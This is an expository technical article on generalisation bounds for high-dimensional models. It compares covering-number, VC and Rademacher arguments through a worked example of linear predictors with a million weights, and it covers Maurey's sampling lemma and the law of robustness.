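# Covering-number and Rademacher bounds on generalisation in high dimensions

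## What a generalisation bound says and when it says nothing

A generalisation bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Two standard proofs start from the whole class of models that the learner could have chosen. The covering-number proof replaces the class with a finite list of representatives and counts them. The Rademacher proof measures how well the class can fit random noise. The common claim that the first depends on dimension and the second does not is true only for some versions of the two proofs.

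### The gap

In supervised learning a model f takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and predicts a label y. A loss function ℓ scores the prediction, from 0 for a good one to 1 for the worst possible. The simplest case is the 0–1 loss, which charges 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. An unknown probability distribution generates the examples, and the learner receives n independent draws from it. Each model then has two averages:

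training loss: L̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

expected loss: L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The generalisation gap is L(f) − L̂(f). Training pushes down the training loss, while anyone who uses the model cares about the expected loss.

Suppose someone picks f before seeing any data. The n losses are then independent numbers in [0,1] with mean L(f), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, gives

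P(L(f) − L̂(f) > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability ζ and solving for ε shows that the gap is at most √(log(1/ζ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − ζ (logarithms are natural throughout). For n = 60,000 and ζ = 0.01, this bound is 0.0062, regardless of the model's size. The same reasoning applies to held-out test sets, because the test examples had no influence on the choice of model. Princeton University's *Basics of generalization theory* acknowledges that an experimenter with held-out data does not need generalisation theory to estimate the gap. The theory's purpose is to explain which choices of architecture, algorithm and data keep the gap small.

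The argument fails on the training data because the learner's choice of model depends on every training example, so that model's losses on those examples are no longer independent (Sutherland 2025, *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*). For example, suppose the labels of ten examples are fair coin tosses, and 1,024 classifiers guess them by tossing coins of their own. Every classifier has an expected loss of 1/2. The chance that a particular one gets all ten labels right is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. If one does, a learner who picks the best performer on the sample gets a model with a training loss of 0, even though its expected loss is still 1/2.

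The usual solution is to bound the gap for every model in the class F at once, which is called uniform convergence. The bound then applies whatever method the learner uses and however much it examines the data, because the model it returns belongs to F. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats taking the worst case over the class as the key point of the construction.

A two-sided version of the guarantee also shows that minimising the training loss is a sensible thing to do. Suppose the training loss of every model in F lies within ε/2 of its expected loss, and let f̂ be the model with the lowest training loss. Then for any other f in F,

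L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + ε/2 ≤ L̂(f) + ε/2 ≤ L(f) + ε.

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step uses the choice of f̂. The proof, from *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), shows that the risk of f̂ is within ε of the lowest risk in the class.

### The bound for a finite class

Let F contain finitely many models, on a list that someone drew up before collecting the data. For each model, the probability of a bad sample, one on which its gap exceeds ε, is at most exp(−2nε²). The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Summing over the list gives

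P(some f in F has a gap above ε) ≤ |F| · exp(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to ζ again and solve. With probability at least 1 − ζ, every f in F satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ √( (log|F| + log(1/ζ)) / (2n) ).

Bounding the gap in both directions costs only a factor of 2 inside the logarithm.

For a million models, with n = 60,000 and ζ = 0.01 as before, log|F| is 13.8 and the bound is 0.0124, exactly double the bound for a single model fixed in advance. The increase is small because the number of models enters only through its logarithm. For the coin-tossing classifiers, the formula gives 0.62 at ζ = 1/2, and a gap of at least 0.5 occurs more than half the time. The union bound is fairly tight there because the 1,024 classifiers err independently, so adding up the probabilities overestimates only slightly.

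Every class of models on a computer is finite. With p parameters stored as 64-bit numbers, there are at most 2^(64p) models, so log|F| is at most about 44p. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give this as a rough estimate and warn that it depends on how the machine represents numbers. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits cuts the figure to about 5.5p, though the models may behave almost exactly as before. Sutherland calculates that log|F| is about 554 million for a 100-megabyte image network, which is small by current standards. To guarantee, with probability only one half, that training finds a network within 20 percentage points of the best in the class, the bound requires about 28 billion examples. Much of this is an artefact of the union bound, which counts two networks in full even if they differ by only 0.00001 in one parameter and have almost identical errors.

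For a class F with real-valued parameters, log|F| is infinite, so the bound needs a substitute that reflects how differently the models behave. One substitute is the logarithm of the number of representatives in a cover, a finite set chosen so that every model in the class is close to at least one representative. Another is Rademacher complexity, which is the highest correlation any model in the class achieves with random ±1 labels on the sample, averaged over draws of the labels.

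### Vacuous, loose, and wrong in trend

With a loss in [0,1], the gap cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more on the gap is true but excludes nothing. Such a bound is called *vacuous*. The finite-class bound is vacuous exactly when log|F| + log(1/ζ) is at least 2n. For losses on other scales, *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls a bound vacuous when it exceeds the largest value the loss can take. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of a bound that guarantees only that a classifier's error is at most some value above 100 per cent.

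A bound on expected loss is the training loss plus the bound on the gap, so a gap bound of 0.9 rules out nothing for a model whose training loss is 0.1, because the sum is 1. A bound below 1 can also tell us little. With two equally common classes, random guessing has an expected error of 1/2, so a bound of 0.7 on the error is not vacuous but is compatible with the model having learned nothing.

A *loose* bound rules out some error rates but lies far above the measured value. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) provides the standard example. It studied networks with up to millions of parameters on a two-class version of MNIST, a dataset of tens of thousands of handwritten digits. Its method, PAC-Bayes, bounds the average error of a randomised network by how far the network's distribution over weights has moved from one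 fixed beforehand. The resulting bounds on test error were between 16 and 22 per cent, while held-out data gave a bound of about 3 per cent. The PAC-Bayes bounds are loose by a factor of five or more, but they prove that the randomised networks learned something. Dziugaite and Roy also evaluated leading Rademacher bounds on networks trained in the ordinary way, and the results were vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) later bounded the error of the trained network itself, without randomisation.

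A bound should also follow the true error's trend as the training set grows. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, include this among seven requirements for a good theory of generalisation error, and list it separately from being non-vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two well-known bounds that depend on the size of the weights. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST samples of different sizes n, and stopped each run once the network classified 99 per cent of its training data by a set margin. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 because the weights moved further on larger samples. Ten times the data therefore cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of nearly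 5, so anyone choosing a training set by these bounds would pick a smaller one. These runs updated the network after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Older bounds that count parameters have a different problem, which is their dependence on the number of parameters p. They shrink with n at the proper rate, 1/√n, even when they are enormous. But *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) observes that the most widely used bound gets worse as the network gains parameters, while the error stays bounded in experiments.

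A bound may be non-vacuous and still fail to explain why a network generalises. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) argues that this is often the case for the well-known bounds for large networks.

### What a vacuous bound leaves open

A small uniform bound is enough to show that a learner generalises. A learner can also generalise when the bound is large, so a vacuous bound does not show that the learner fails to generalise.

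A uniform bound can be vacuous even when the learner's own gap is small. Suppose F contains every possible function from inputs to labels, and the learner ignores its data and always returns the same function f₀. In the setting above, Hoeffding's inequality alone bounds this learner's gap by 0.0062. But if no single input has appreciable probability, F also contains a function that is right on all n training examples and wrong nearly everywhere else. The largest gap in F is therefore practically 1, and any uniform bound over F is vacuous or nearly so. F is larger than it needs to be, since this learner can only return f₀, and much recent work tries to shrink the class in this way. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) starts from the premise that uniform bounds over the entire parameter space are vacuous for deep networks, and reviews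 attempts to consider only the part that training visits.

In binary classification, a class is learnable if and only if uniform convergence holds for it. But "learnable" here means that some learning rule succeeds on every distribution of data, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that one algorithm can generalise well on one distribution even if the class is not learnable in this sense. The equivalence also covers only supervised classification and regression. *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, proves that uniform convergence is not necessary for learnability in a broader range of learning problems. Stability characterises learnability there, which means roughly that changing one training example changes the result very little.

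A vacuous bound does not show that better bounds are impossible. Dziugaite and Roy noted that their vacuous results did not rule out useful bounds under the same or similar assumptions.

### Which dimension

"High-dimensional" can refer to the number of adjustable parameters, p, or to the number of input coordinates, d. The two are equal for a linear predictor, because each coordinate has one weight, but they can differ for networks. For example, the digit classifiers of Nagarajan and Kolter have d = 784 pixels and p of about four million. The meaning of d also varies between papers. Leroux and colleagues use it for the number of parameters, as do Dziugaite and Roy, while Nagarajan and Kolter use it for the depth of the network.

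A parameter count does not by itself measure capacity. Zhao gives the example of classifiers that output the sign of sin(*a*x), where *a* is the only adjustable number. Making *a* large enough can reproduce any pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points.

The sample size n can also act as a dimension. A model's outputs on the n training inputs form one point in n-dimensional space, however large p is. If a class of models can produce any outputs on the sample, its points fill all n dimensions. Its complexity then grows in proportion to n, and dividing by n leaves a constant that more data does not reduce.

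### A running example

One class of models is simple enough to carry through both methods of proof. It consists of the linear predictors f(x) = w·x with

- p = d = 1,000,000, so a million weights for a million input coordinates;
- weight vectors w of Euclidean norm at most 10;
- inputs x of Euclidean norm at most 1;
- n = 60,000 training examples;
- a loss in [0,1] that is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, meaning that moving the prediction by some amount moves the loss by at most that amount.

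The ramp loss is one such loss. With labels y = ±1, it equals 1 when y·f(x) is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as y·f(x) rises to 1, and stays at 0 beyond that. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so any upper bound on the expected ramp loss also bounds the misclassification rate.

This class has nearly 17 parameters per training example, and its predictions lie between −10 and 10. For any one predictor fixed in advance, the generalisation gap is at most 0.0062 with 99 per cent probability. A bound for the whole class is informative only if it is below 1.

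## Covering the parameter space and counting the pieces

The simplest covering proof rounds each parameter vector to the nearest point of a cover. It then applies the finite-class bound to the cover's points and adds the rounding error.

### The argument step by step

Suppose the parameter vector w lies in a ball of radius R in p-dimensional space, and the loss is L-Lipschitz in w, so moving w by a distance δ changes the loss on any example by at most Lδ. Before seeing the data, we choose a δ-cover of the ball, which is a set of points w₁, …, w_N such that every w in the ball is within δ of at least one of them.

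The finite-class bound holds for these N representatives. With probability at least 1 − ζ, each of them has a gap of at most √((log N + log(1/ζ))/(2n)). Now take any other w in the ball, and let w′ be the representative nearest to it. The losses of w and w′ differ by at most Lδ on every example, so their training losses differ by at most Lδ, and so do their expected losses. In the worst case, moving from w′ to w raises the expected loss by Lδ and lowers the training loss by Lδ, which widens the gap by 2Lδ. So with probability at least 1 − ζ, every w in the ball satisfies

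gap(w) ≤ 2Lδ + √( (log N + log(1/ζ)) / (2n) ).

Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, prove the two-sided version, which has 2N in place of N. Wu (2025), in *Statistical Foundation of Learning*, starts from a cover of the functions themselves, in which two models count as close only if their outputs are close on every possible input. A δ-cover of the parameters automatically gives such a cover, at scale Lδ if the outputs are L-Lipschitz in the parameters. Closeness on the training inputs alone would not be enough for this proof, because the expected loss averages over inputs outside the sample. (The next section relaxes that requirement.)

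The formula does not mention p. The number of parameters comes in through N.

### Counting by volume

The volume of a ball in p dimensions is proportional to the p-th power of its radius, and estimating N requires little else.

Comparing volumes gives a lower bound on N. In multiples of the unit ball's volume, N balls of radius δ have a total volume of at most Nδ^p. They can cover a ball of radius R, which has volume R^p, only if Nδ^p ≥ R^p, so N ≥ (R/δ)^p.

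For the upper limit, place points in the large ball one at a time, each more than δ away from all the earlier ones, until there is no room for another. These points form a δ-cover, since any point they failed to cover could have joined the list. The balls of radius δ/2 around them do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + δ/2. Comparing volumes gives N(δ/2)^p ≤ (R + δ/2)^p. Together,

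(R/δ)^p ≤ N ≤ (1 + 2R/δ)^p.

Wu gives this proof for the unit ball. Rebeschini's *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining* states a slightly simpler upper limit, (3R/δ)^p for δ ≤ R. With R/δ = 1,000, a line segment needs between 1,000 and 2,001 representatives, and a disc needs between one million and about four million. In a million dimensions, the number of representatives has more than three million digits.

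Taking logarithms turns the exponent into a factor:

p log(R/δ) ≤ log N ≤ p log(1 + 2R/δ).

So the metric entropy is still proportional to p, but each parameter contributes less. At R/δ = 1,000 the contribution is at most 7.6 nats, or about 11 bits, compared with 44 nats for the 64-bit numbers in the previous section.

Each parameter usually adds a modest amount to log N, but it can add an enormous amount. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) constructs a three-layer network with a single adjustable number *a*, whose output changes by at most |*a* − *a*′| when *a* changes to *a*′. For up to 2^d/100 random inputs with random ±1 labels, there is very probably a value of *a* for which the network reproduces at least three quarters of the labels. This is consistent with the covering bound even though p = 1, because *a* ranges up to 2^(2^d), so log N is at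 least about 0.69 × 2^d, which is many times n. The bound is therefore vacuous, as it should be for a class that can fit most of the random labels.

### The running example

For the linear predictors of the running example, R = 10 and p = 1,000,000. Inputs have norm at most 1, so changing w to w′ changes the prediction w·x by at most ‖w − w′‖. The loss is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, so L = 1. With ζ = 0.01, the confidence term adds only 4.6 to a log N of several million. The bound for n = 60,000 is as follows.

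| δ | log N, upper limit (millions) | Rounding term 2δ | Counting term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.90 | 0.002 | 9.08 | 9.09 |
| 0.01 | 7.60 | 0.02 | 7.96 | 7.98 |
| 0.1 | 5.30 | 0.2 | 6.65 | 6.85 |
| 0.35 | 4.06 | 0.7 | 5.82 | 6.52 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 1 | 5.56 | 6.56 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 4 | 4.47 | 8.47 |

At δ = 0.01 the bound is about 8.0, although the gap cannot exceed 1. Coarser covers help very little, because log N depends only logarithmically on δ. Making the cover fifty times coarser, from 0.01 to 0.5, roughly halves log N and reduces the counting term from 7.96 to 5.56. At δ = 0.5 the rounding term alone is 1, so the bound is vacuous however few pieces the cover has. The best value of δ is near 0.35, where the bound is about 6.5.

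A more efficient cover would not make the bound informative either. The bound can be informative only if δ is below 0.5, and the lower volume limit then puts log N above 10⁶ × log 20, or about 3.0 million, for any placement of the representatives, so the counting term is at least 5.0. More generally, if p log(2LR) is at least 2n, no value of δ makes this bound informative. With R = 10, L = 1 and n = 60,000, this happens from about 40,000 parameters upwards, so the bound is uninformative even for some classes with fewer parameters than training examples. Wu similarly finds that counting k-bit parameters guarantees generalisation only in the under-parametrised regime.

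With more data, the bound would eventually drop below 1, at about 3.7 million examples if δ is near 0.04. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 6 × 10⁸ examples at δ = 0.01, some 10,000 times the actual sample, and still about 5 × 10⁸ at the best δ. With 100 parameters instead of a million, the original 60,000 examples would give a bound of 0.10.

### Sets with fewer dimensions than parameters

The volume count assumed that w could be anywhere in a ball. If the parameters are confined to a thinner set W, fewer representatives may do, and the Minkowski dimension measures how many fewer. Write N_δ(W) for the size of the smallest δ-cover of W. The upper Minkowski dimension of W is the upper limit, as δ goes to 0, of

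log N_δ(W) / log(1/δ).

Covering a curve of finite length takes a number of balls proportional to 1/δ, so the curve has dimension 1 even in a space with a million coordinates. A bounded piece of a k-dimensional subspace has dimension k. Fractals can have non-integer dimensions.

For a fixed set W of finite diameter, and a loss in [0,B] that is L-Lipschitz in the parameters, Şimşekli and colleagues obtain a bound of

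gap(w) ≤ B √( (2 dim(W) log(nL²) + log(1/ζ)) / n )

for all w in W at once, with probability at least 1 − ζ, provided n is large enough. They prove it on the way to results about the paths that training follows, a subject for a later section, and Leroux and colleagues restate it as the standard covering bound for a fixed set. The proof is the argument above with δ = 1/(L√n). The rounding term is then only 2/√n. Once δ is small enough, log N is at most 2 dim(W) log(1/δ), which equals dim(W) log(nL²). The factor of 2 is there because the dimension describes the count only in the limit. How large n must be depends on how quickly W approaches that limit, and Şimşekli and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is not known in advance.

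Replacing p with dim(W) makes no difference if W contains a ball, however tiny. Suppose the ball has radius r. By the lower volume limit, W needs at least (r/δ)^p representatives, so the ratio in the definition is at least

p · (log r + log(1/δ)) / log(1/δ).

As δ goes to 0, log(1/δ) grows without limit while log r stays fixed, so the expression tends to p. No bounded set in p-dimensional space has a larger dimension, so the dimension of W is exactly p. A ball of radius one millionth has the same dimension as the ball of radius 10 in the running example. For that example, the theorem gives a bound of about 19 instead of 8, because its simplifications more than double the bound.

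The covering number can be much smaller if W contains no p-dimensional ball. Suppose only s of the million weights may differ from zero, but the learner may choose which ones after seeing the data. There are at most p^s ways to choose the positions, and each choice leaves an s-dimensional ball to cover. Bubeck and Sellke use this count for sparse classes, and it gives log N ≤ s(log p + log(1 + 2R/δ)). With s = 100 and δ = 0.01, log N is about 2,140 and the gap is at most 0.15. This bound depends on the total number of weights only through log p, which is 13.8. The limit s must be fixed in advance, so the bound does not apply to a learner that searches the full ball and happens to return a sparse vector.

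### Networks, and counting labellings

A network's output can be extremely sensitive to its weights, because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. For a network with D layers, weights of absolute value at most 1, inputs of norm at most 1 and no shared weights, Bubeck and Sellke's calculation allows a Lipschitz constant of L = p^D, which is about 10³³ when p = 4 million and D = 5. To keep the rounding term 2Lδ small, δ must shrink in proportion to 1/L, but this adds only log L = D log p to the metric entropy for each parameter. The metric entropy is then of order pD log p. For a network of this size trained on 60,000 images, the resulting bound on the gap is above 50.

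In classification, we can also count pieces without rounding, by counting the labellings that a class of classifiers produces. On m given inputs, the class can produce at most 2^m different labellings, and often produces far fewer. The growth function is the largest number of labellings that the class produces on any m inputs. The VC dimension V, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest m for which the growth function equals 2^m. Rebeschini bounds the Rademacher complexity of such a class by a constant times √(V/n), with V in place of log N.

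*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) nearly settled the value of V for networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. The largest VC dimension of a network with p parameters and D layers lies between c·pD log(p/D) and C·pD log p, for some constants c and C. The metric entropy of the parameter cover has the same form, with each parameter contributing about D log p.

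Bartlett and colleagues derive their upper bound by counting labellings. For large m, a ReLU network produces at most (4emD)^(pD̄) of them, where D̄ is an average depth between 1 and D. As with the volume count, the exponent is proportional to the number of parameters. For the lower bound, they store the labels of many inputs in the binary digits of a single weight and use the later layers to read off several digits at a time. A deeper network can read more digits, so each weight can determine more labels. This construction shows that the factor D cannot be removed by tighter counting, at least for the worst network of a given size.

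Unlike the parameter-space covering number, the VC dimension requires neither bounded weights nor a Lipschitz condition, but for the same reason it cannot take advantage of small weights. In the running example, the classifiers that output the sign of w·x have V = 1,000,000. Limiting the norm of w to 10 does not change this, because multiplying w by a positive number does not change any sign. The quantity √(V/n) is 4.1, before multiplying by any constant. The 60,000 examples have only 2^60,000 possible labellings, however many parameters there are. A bound that uses the count of labellings directly therefore levels off at a constant, while the parameter-space bound keeps growing with p, though both are vacuous by that stage.

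### When a large input dimension helps

The union bound depends on both the number of representatives and how far a single representative's average can stray from its mean. So far, the bound on this deviation has been Hoeffding's inequality, which gives order 1/√n and uses no information about the inputs. For some distributions, the deviation is much smaller when the inputs are high-dimensional.

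The relevant condition is called isoperimetry. A distribution of inputs satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f that is M-Lipschitz in the input,

P( |f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −d t² / (2cM²) ).

Here M limits how fast the output changes with the input, whereas L above concerned changes in the parameters. The uniform distribution on the unit sphere satisfies the condition with a c that does not grow with d, and so does a Gaussian whose coordinates each have variance 1/d. Under either, f(x) typically lies within about M/√d of its mean. For linear functions, this is because w·x is a sum of d small terms of either sign, most of which cancel. Averaging over n examples reduces the deviation to about M/√(nd).

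Bubeck and Sellke use this to bound how well a model can match random signs σᵢ = ±1. They split each output into its mean and a remainder:

(1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) = E f · (1/n) Σ σᵢ + (1/n) Σ σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − E f).

The first part is of order 1/√n. It depends on the model only through a factor of at most 1, since the outputs lie in [−1,1], so a single estimate of the average sign covers every model at once and needs no union bound. The second part does need one, but each model's deviation there is only about M√(c/(nd)). The union bound multiplies this by about √(log N). For any bounded loss that is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, the gap is then at most of order

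max( 1/√n, M √(c log N / (nd)) ),

apart from the confidence term. Since log N is proportional to p, the second quantity is governed by p/(nd) instead of p/n. Nothing has changed in the cover. It is as large as before, but each representative is less likely to go wrong.

Suppose the inputs in the running example are uniform on the unit sphere. One predictor's average correlation with random signs then has a standard deviation of at most 10/√(nd), or 0.00004. Allowing for all the representatives at δ = 0.01 raises this to 0.16, and rounding adds 0.01. A later section shows that twice such a correlation bounds the gap, which gives a bound of about 0.34 here, compared with 8.0 from the same cover and Hoeffding's inequality.

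However, on a typical input from the sphere, a predictor with weight norm 10 and d = 1,000,000 outputs a number of size about 0.01. Every model in the class therefore has a ramp loss close to 1 on nearly every input, and the gap is small because none of the models predicts well. Outputs of order 1 would require M to be about √d, or 1,000. The factor d then cancels, and the bound returns to order √(log N/n). The improved bound is more useful when the data form k clusters, each satisfying isoperimetry separately, because a smooth function can then take a different value on each cluster and stay nearly constant within it. Bubeck and Sellke's bound covers this case, with √(k/n) in place of 1/√n.

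Bubeck and Sellke mainly use the bound to infer a lower limit on a model's Lipschitz constant M from its training error. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance σ² and the model's mean squared training error is clearly below σ². The model must then have fitted some of the noise, which smooth models in a small class cannot do. M must therefore be at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far the error is below σ². They call this the law of robustness. It implies that fitting the data smoothly takes about nd parameters, although about n can be enough if the fit need not be smooth. The order nd is essentially the best possible, because a sum of n small bumps, one centred on each training input, fits any labels smoothly with n(d + 1) parameters.

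Using the number of pixels as d probably overstates the benefit for real data. Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to hold with an effective dimension in place of d, and cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. They describe their comparison with trained networks as highly speculative.

Covering the parameters also restricts the law to networks with bounded weights, because an unbounded set of weights has no finite cover. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) removes this restriction for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units by covering the functions instead. Each unit creates a kink in the function, and kinks along different hyperplanes cannot cancel everywhere. A function with Lipschitz constant M therefore cannot have a kink much sharper than 2M, whatever weights produced it. Rewriting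 the network in terms of its kinks gives a metric entropy of order md log(md) for m units, omitting the dependence on M and the cover's accuracy inside the logarithm. Since p is about md, this matches the count for bounded weights, and M must be at least of order √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor. With three layers, the law does require bounded weights, as Bubeck and Sellke's one-parameter network shows. In Shmalo's estimate for a single function, the exponent contains the larger of 1 and a multiple of d/M², so the gain from dimension disappears when M reaches about √d.

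High dimension brings no gain without some condition on the inputs. If all the inputs lie along one line, for example, w·x can vary between −10 and 10 however many coordinates x has. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to arbitrary bounded data, but the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant drops to order √(n/p), with no factor of d.

Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studies an intermediate condition, under which large deviations are exponentially rare but not as rare as for a Gaussian. The full rate √(nd/p) holds as long as Q ≤ 61n, where Q is essentially the metric entropy of the parameter cover plus a confidence term. For larger Q, the guaranteed Lipschitz constant may fall by a factor of order √(Q/n), and Peter constructs data with independent Laplace-distributed coordinates for which a loss of this order occurs once Q is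 vastly larger than n. A class with the running example's metric entropy of 7.6 million would exceed the threshold of 61n, which is 3.66 million.

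## How the choice of distance changes the size of a cover

The loss depends on a predictor only through its outputs, so a proof can cover the outputs instead of the weights. Whether this helps depends on which inputs we use to compare the outputs.

### Comparing outputs on every possible input

Suppose two predictors count as close only if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input of norm at most 1. For linear predictors, this is no easier than covering the weights. As in the previous section, the outputs of w and w′ differ by at most ‖w − w′‖, and the input pointing along w − w′ attains that value. So

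max over ‖x‖ ≤ 1 of |w·x − w′·x| = ‖w − w′‖.

A cover in this distance is therefore a cover of the ball of weight vectors. If the largest allowed weight norm is B, the volume count from the previous section requires at least (B/ε)^p representatives, so no choice of representatives can remove the factor p from the metric entropy. With B = 10 and ε = 0.1, the metric entropy of the running example is between 4.6 and 5.3 million.

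The distance is so strict because the worst input can point in any direction in a million-dimensional space. The 60,000 training inputs span at most 60,000 dimensions. If w − w′ is perpendicular to every training input, the two predictors have identical outputs on the whole sample, even though their weight vectors may be as much as 20 apart. The weights can therefore move in at least 940,000 independent directions without changing any training output.

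### Comparing outputs on the sample

The sample distance ignores those directions. It is the root-mean-square difference between two models' outputs on the training inputs:

( (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² )^(1/2).

Each model is now represented only by its n outputs on the sample, so the class becomes a set of vectors in n-dimensional space. Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* recommend this restriction because it turns a problem about functions into one about covering vectors. Below, the sample norm |v| is the root mean square of the entries of v.

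Distance on the sample can also be measured by the mean absolute difference or the largest difference. The mean absolute difference is at most the root-mean-square difference, which is at most the largest difference on the sample, which is at most the largest difference over all inputs. A cover in one distance is also a cover at the same radius in any smaller distance, so the covering numbers follow the same order, as Rebeschini notes for the three sample distances.

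Restricting the comparison to the sample already reduces the count. In the running example, the output vectors have sample norm at most 10 and lie in n dimensions, so the volume count applies with n in place of p. At ε = 0.1, it falls from 5.3 million to 318,000. But this count grows in proportion to n, so more data would not improve the resulting bound.

### Maurey's sampling argument

A lemma usually attributed to Bernard Maurey gives a better count. It approximates every output vector by an average of a few vectors from one fixed list.

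Let Xⱼ be the j-th feature column, meaning the n values that input coordinate j takes on the sample, and let cⱼ be its sample norm. Every input has norm at most 1, so

c₁² + … + c_p² = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ 1.

The output vector of w is Σⱼ wⱼXⱼ. Rescale each column to have sample norm B by setting Uⱼ = BXⱼ/cⱼ, leaving out any column that is zero throughout. Then

Σⱼ wⱼXⱼ = Σⱼ qⱼ · sign(wⱼ)Uⱼ, where qⱼ = |wⱼ|cⱼ/B.

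By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σⱼ |wⱼ|cⱼ ≤ ‖w‖ · (Σⱼ cⱼ²)^(1/2) ≤ B, so the numbers qⱼ sum to at most 1. If they sum to less than 1, we assign the remainder to the zero vector. The output vector is then a weighted average of signed, rescaled columns.

Next, treat the weights as probabilities. Draw a random vector V that equals sign(wⱼ)Uⱼ with probability qⱼ and is zero otherwise, so that its mean is exactly the output vector of w. Average k independent draws and call the result V̄. Independent errors partly cancel, and

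E|V̄ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼ|² ≤ E|V|²/k ≤ B²/k.

At least one outcome must have an error no larger than the mean error, so some average of k signed columns lies within B/√k of the output vector. The random draw serves only to prove that such an average exists.

It remains to count the averages. Each draw has at most 2p + 1 possible values: p columns with two signs each, and zero. There are at most (2p + 1)^k sequences of draws, and the same list of averages serves every w in the class. Taking k = ⌈B²/ε²⌉ makes the error at most ε, which gives

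log N ≤ ⌈B²/ε²⌉ · log(2p + 1).

The bound now grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, p. In the running example at ε = 0.1, k is 10,000 and log(2p + 1) is 14.5, so the metric entropy is at most about 145,000.

| ε | All inputs, by volume | Sample, by volume in n dimensions | Sample, by Maurey's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,045,000 | 183,000 | 1,450 |
| 0.1 | 5,303,000 | 318,000 | 145,000 |
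| 0.05 | 5,994,000 | 360,000 | 580,000 |
| 0.01 | 7,601,000 | 456,000 | 14,510,000 |

Halving ε quadruples Maurey's bound on the log of the cover's size but adds at most 0.7 per dimension to a volume bound, so Maurey's bound is smaller only when ε is large enough. The threshold is about 0.014 against the volume bound for all inputs and about 0.065 against the n-dimensional one.

Some of the growth at fine scales comes from counting the same draws separately for each order, even though their average does not depend on the order. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) states the lemma in terms of how many times each vector appears. Counting those combinations instead of sequences lowers the figure at ε = 0.1 from 145,000 to about 63,000. At ε = 0.001 it lowers the figure from 1.45 billion to about 9.8 million, almost the same as the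 volume count for all inputs.

The representatives are linear predictors, but some may have weight norms above B, because rescaling a column with small values requires a large weight. This is harmless because, if a proof needs representatives from inside the class, we can replace each one with a nearby member, which at worst doubles ε.

### Zhang's theorem and the role of rescaling

Zhang (2002), in *Covering Number Bounds of Certain Regularized Linear Function Classes*, proved the bound for a family of norms. Write ‖x‖_q for (Σⱼ |xⱼ|^q)^(1/q), so that q = 2 is the Euclidean norm. Suppose ‖x‖_q ≤ b for every input and ‖w‖_r ≤ a for every weight vector, where 2 ≤ q < ∞ and 1/q + 1/r = 1. Then, in the sample distance,

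log N ≤ ⌈a²b²/ε²⌉ · log(2p + 1).

The proof is the one above, with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz.

Trauger and Tewari's *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023) credits Zhang with the first use of Maurey's lemma in this setting, though Zhang's abstract mentions earlier studies that used the method. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky credit Zhang with the rescaling step. Without rescaling, the number of draws the lemma requires depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which can reach B√p for a vector of Euclidean norm B, and on the sample norm of the largest column. If one input coordinate is much larger than the others, this number can be up to p times greater than with rescaling.

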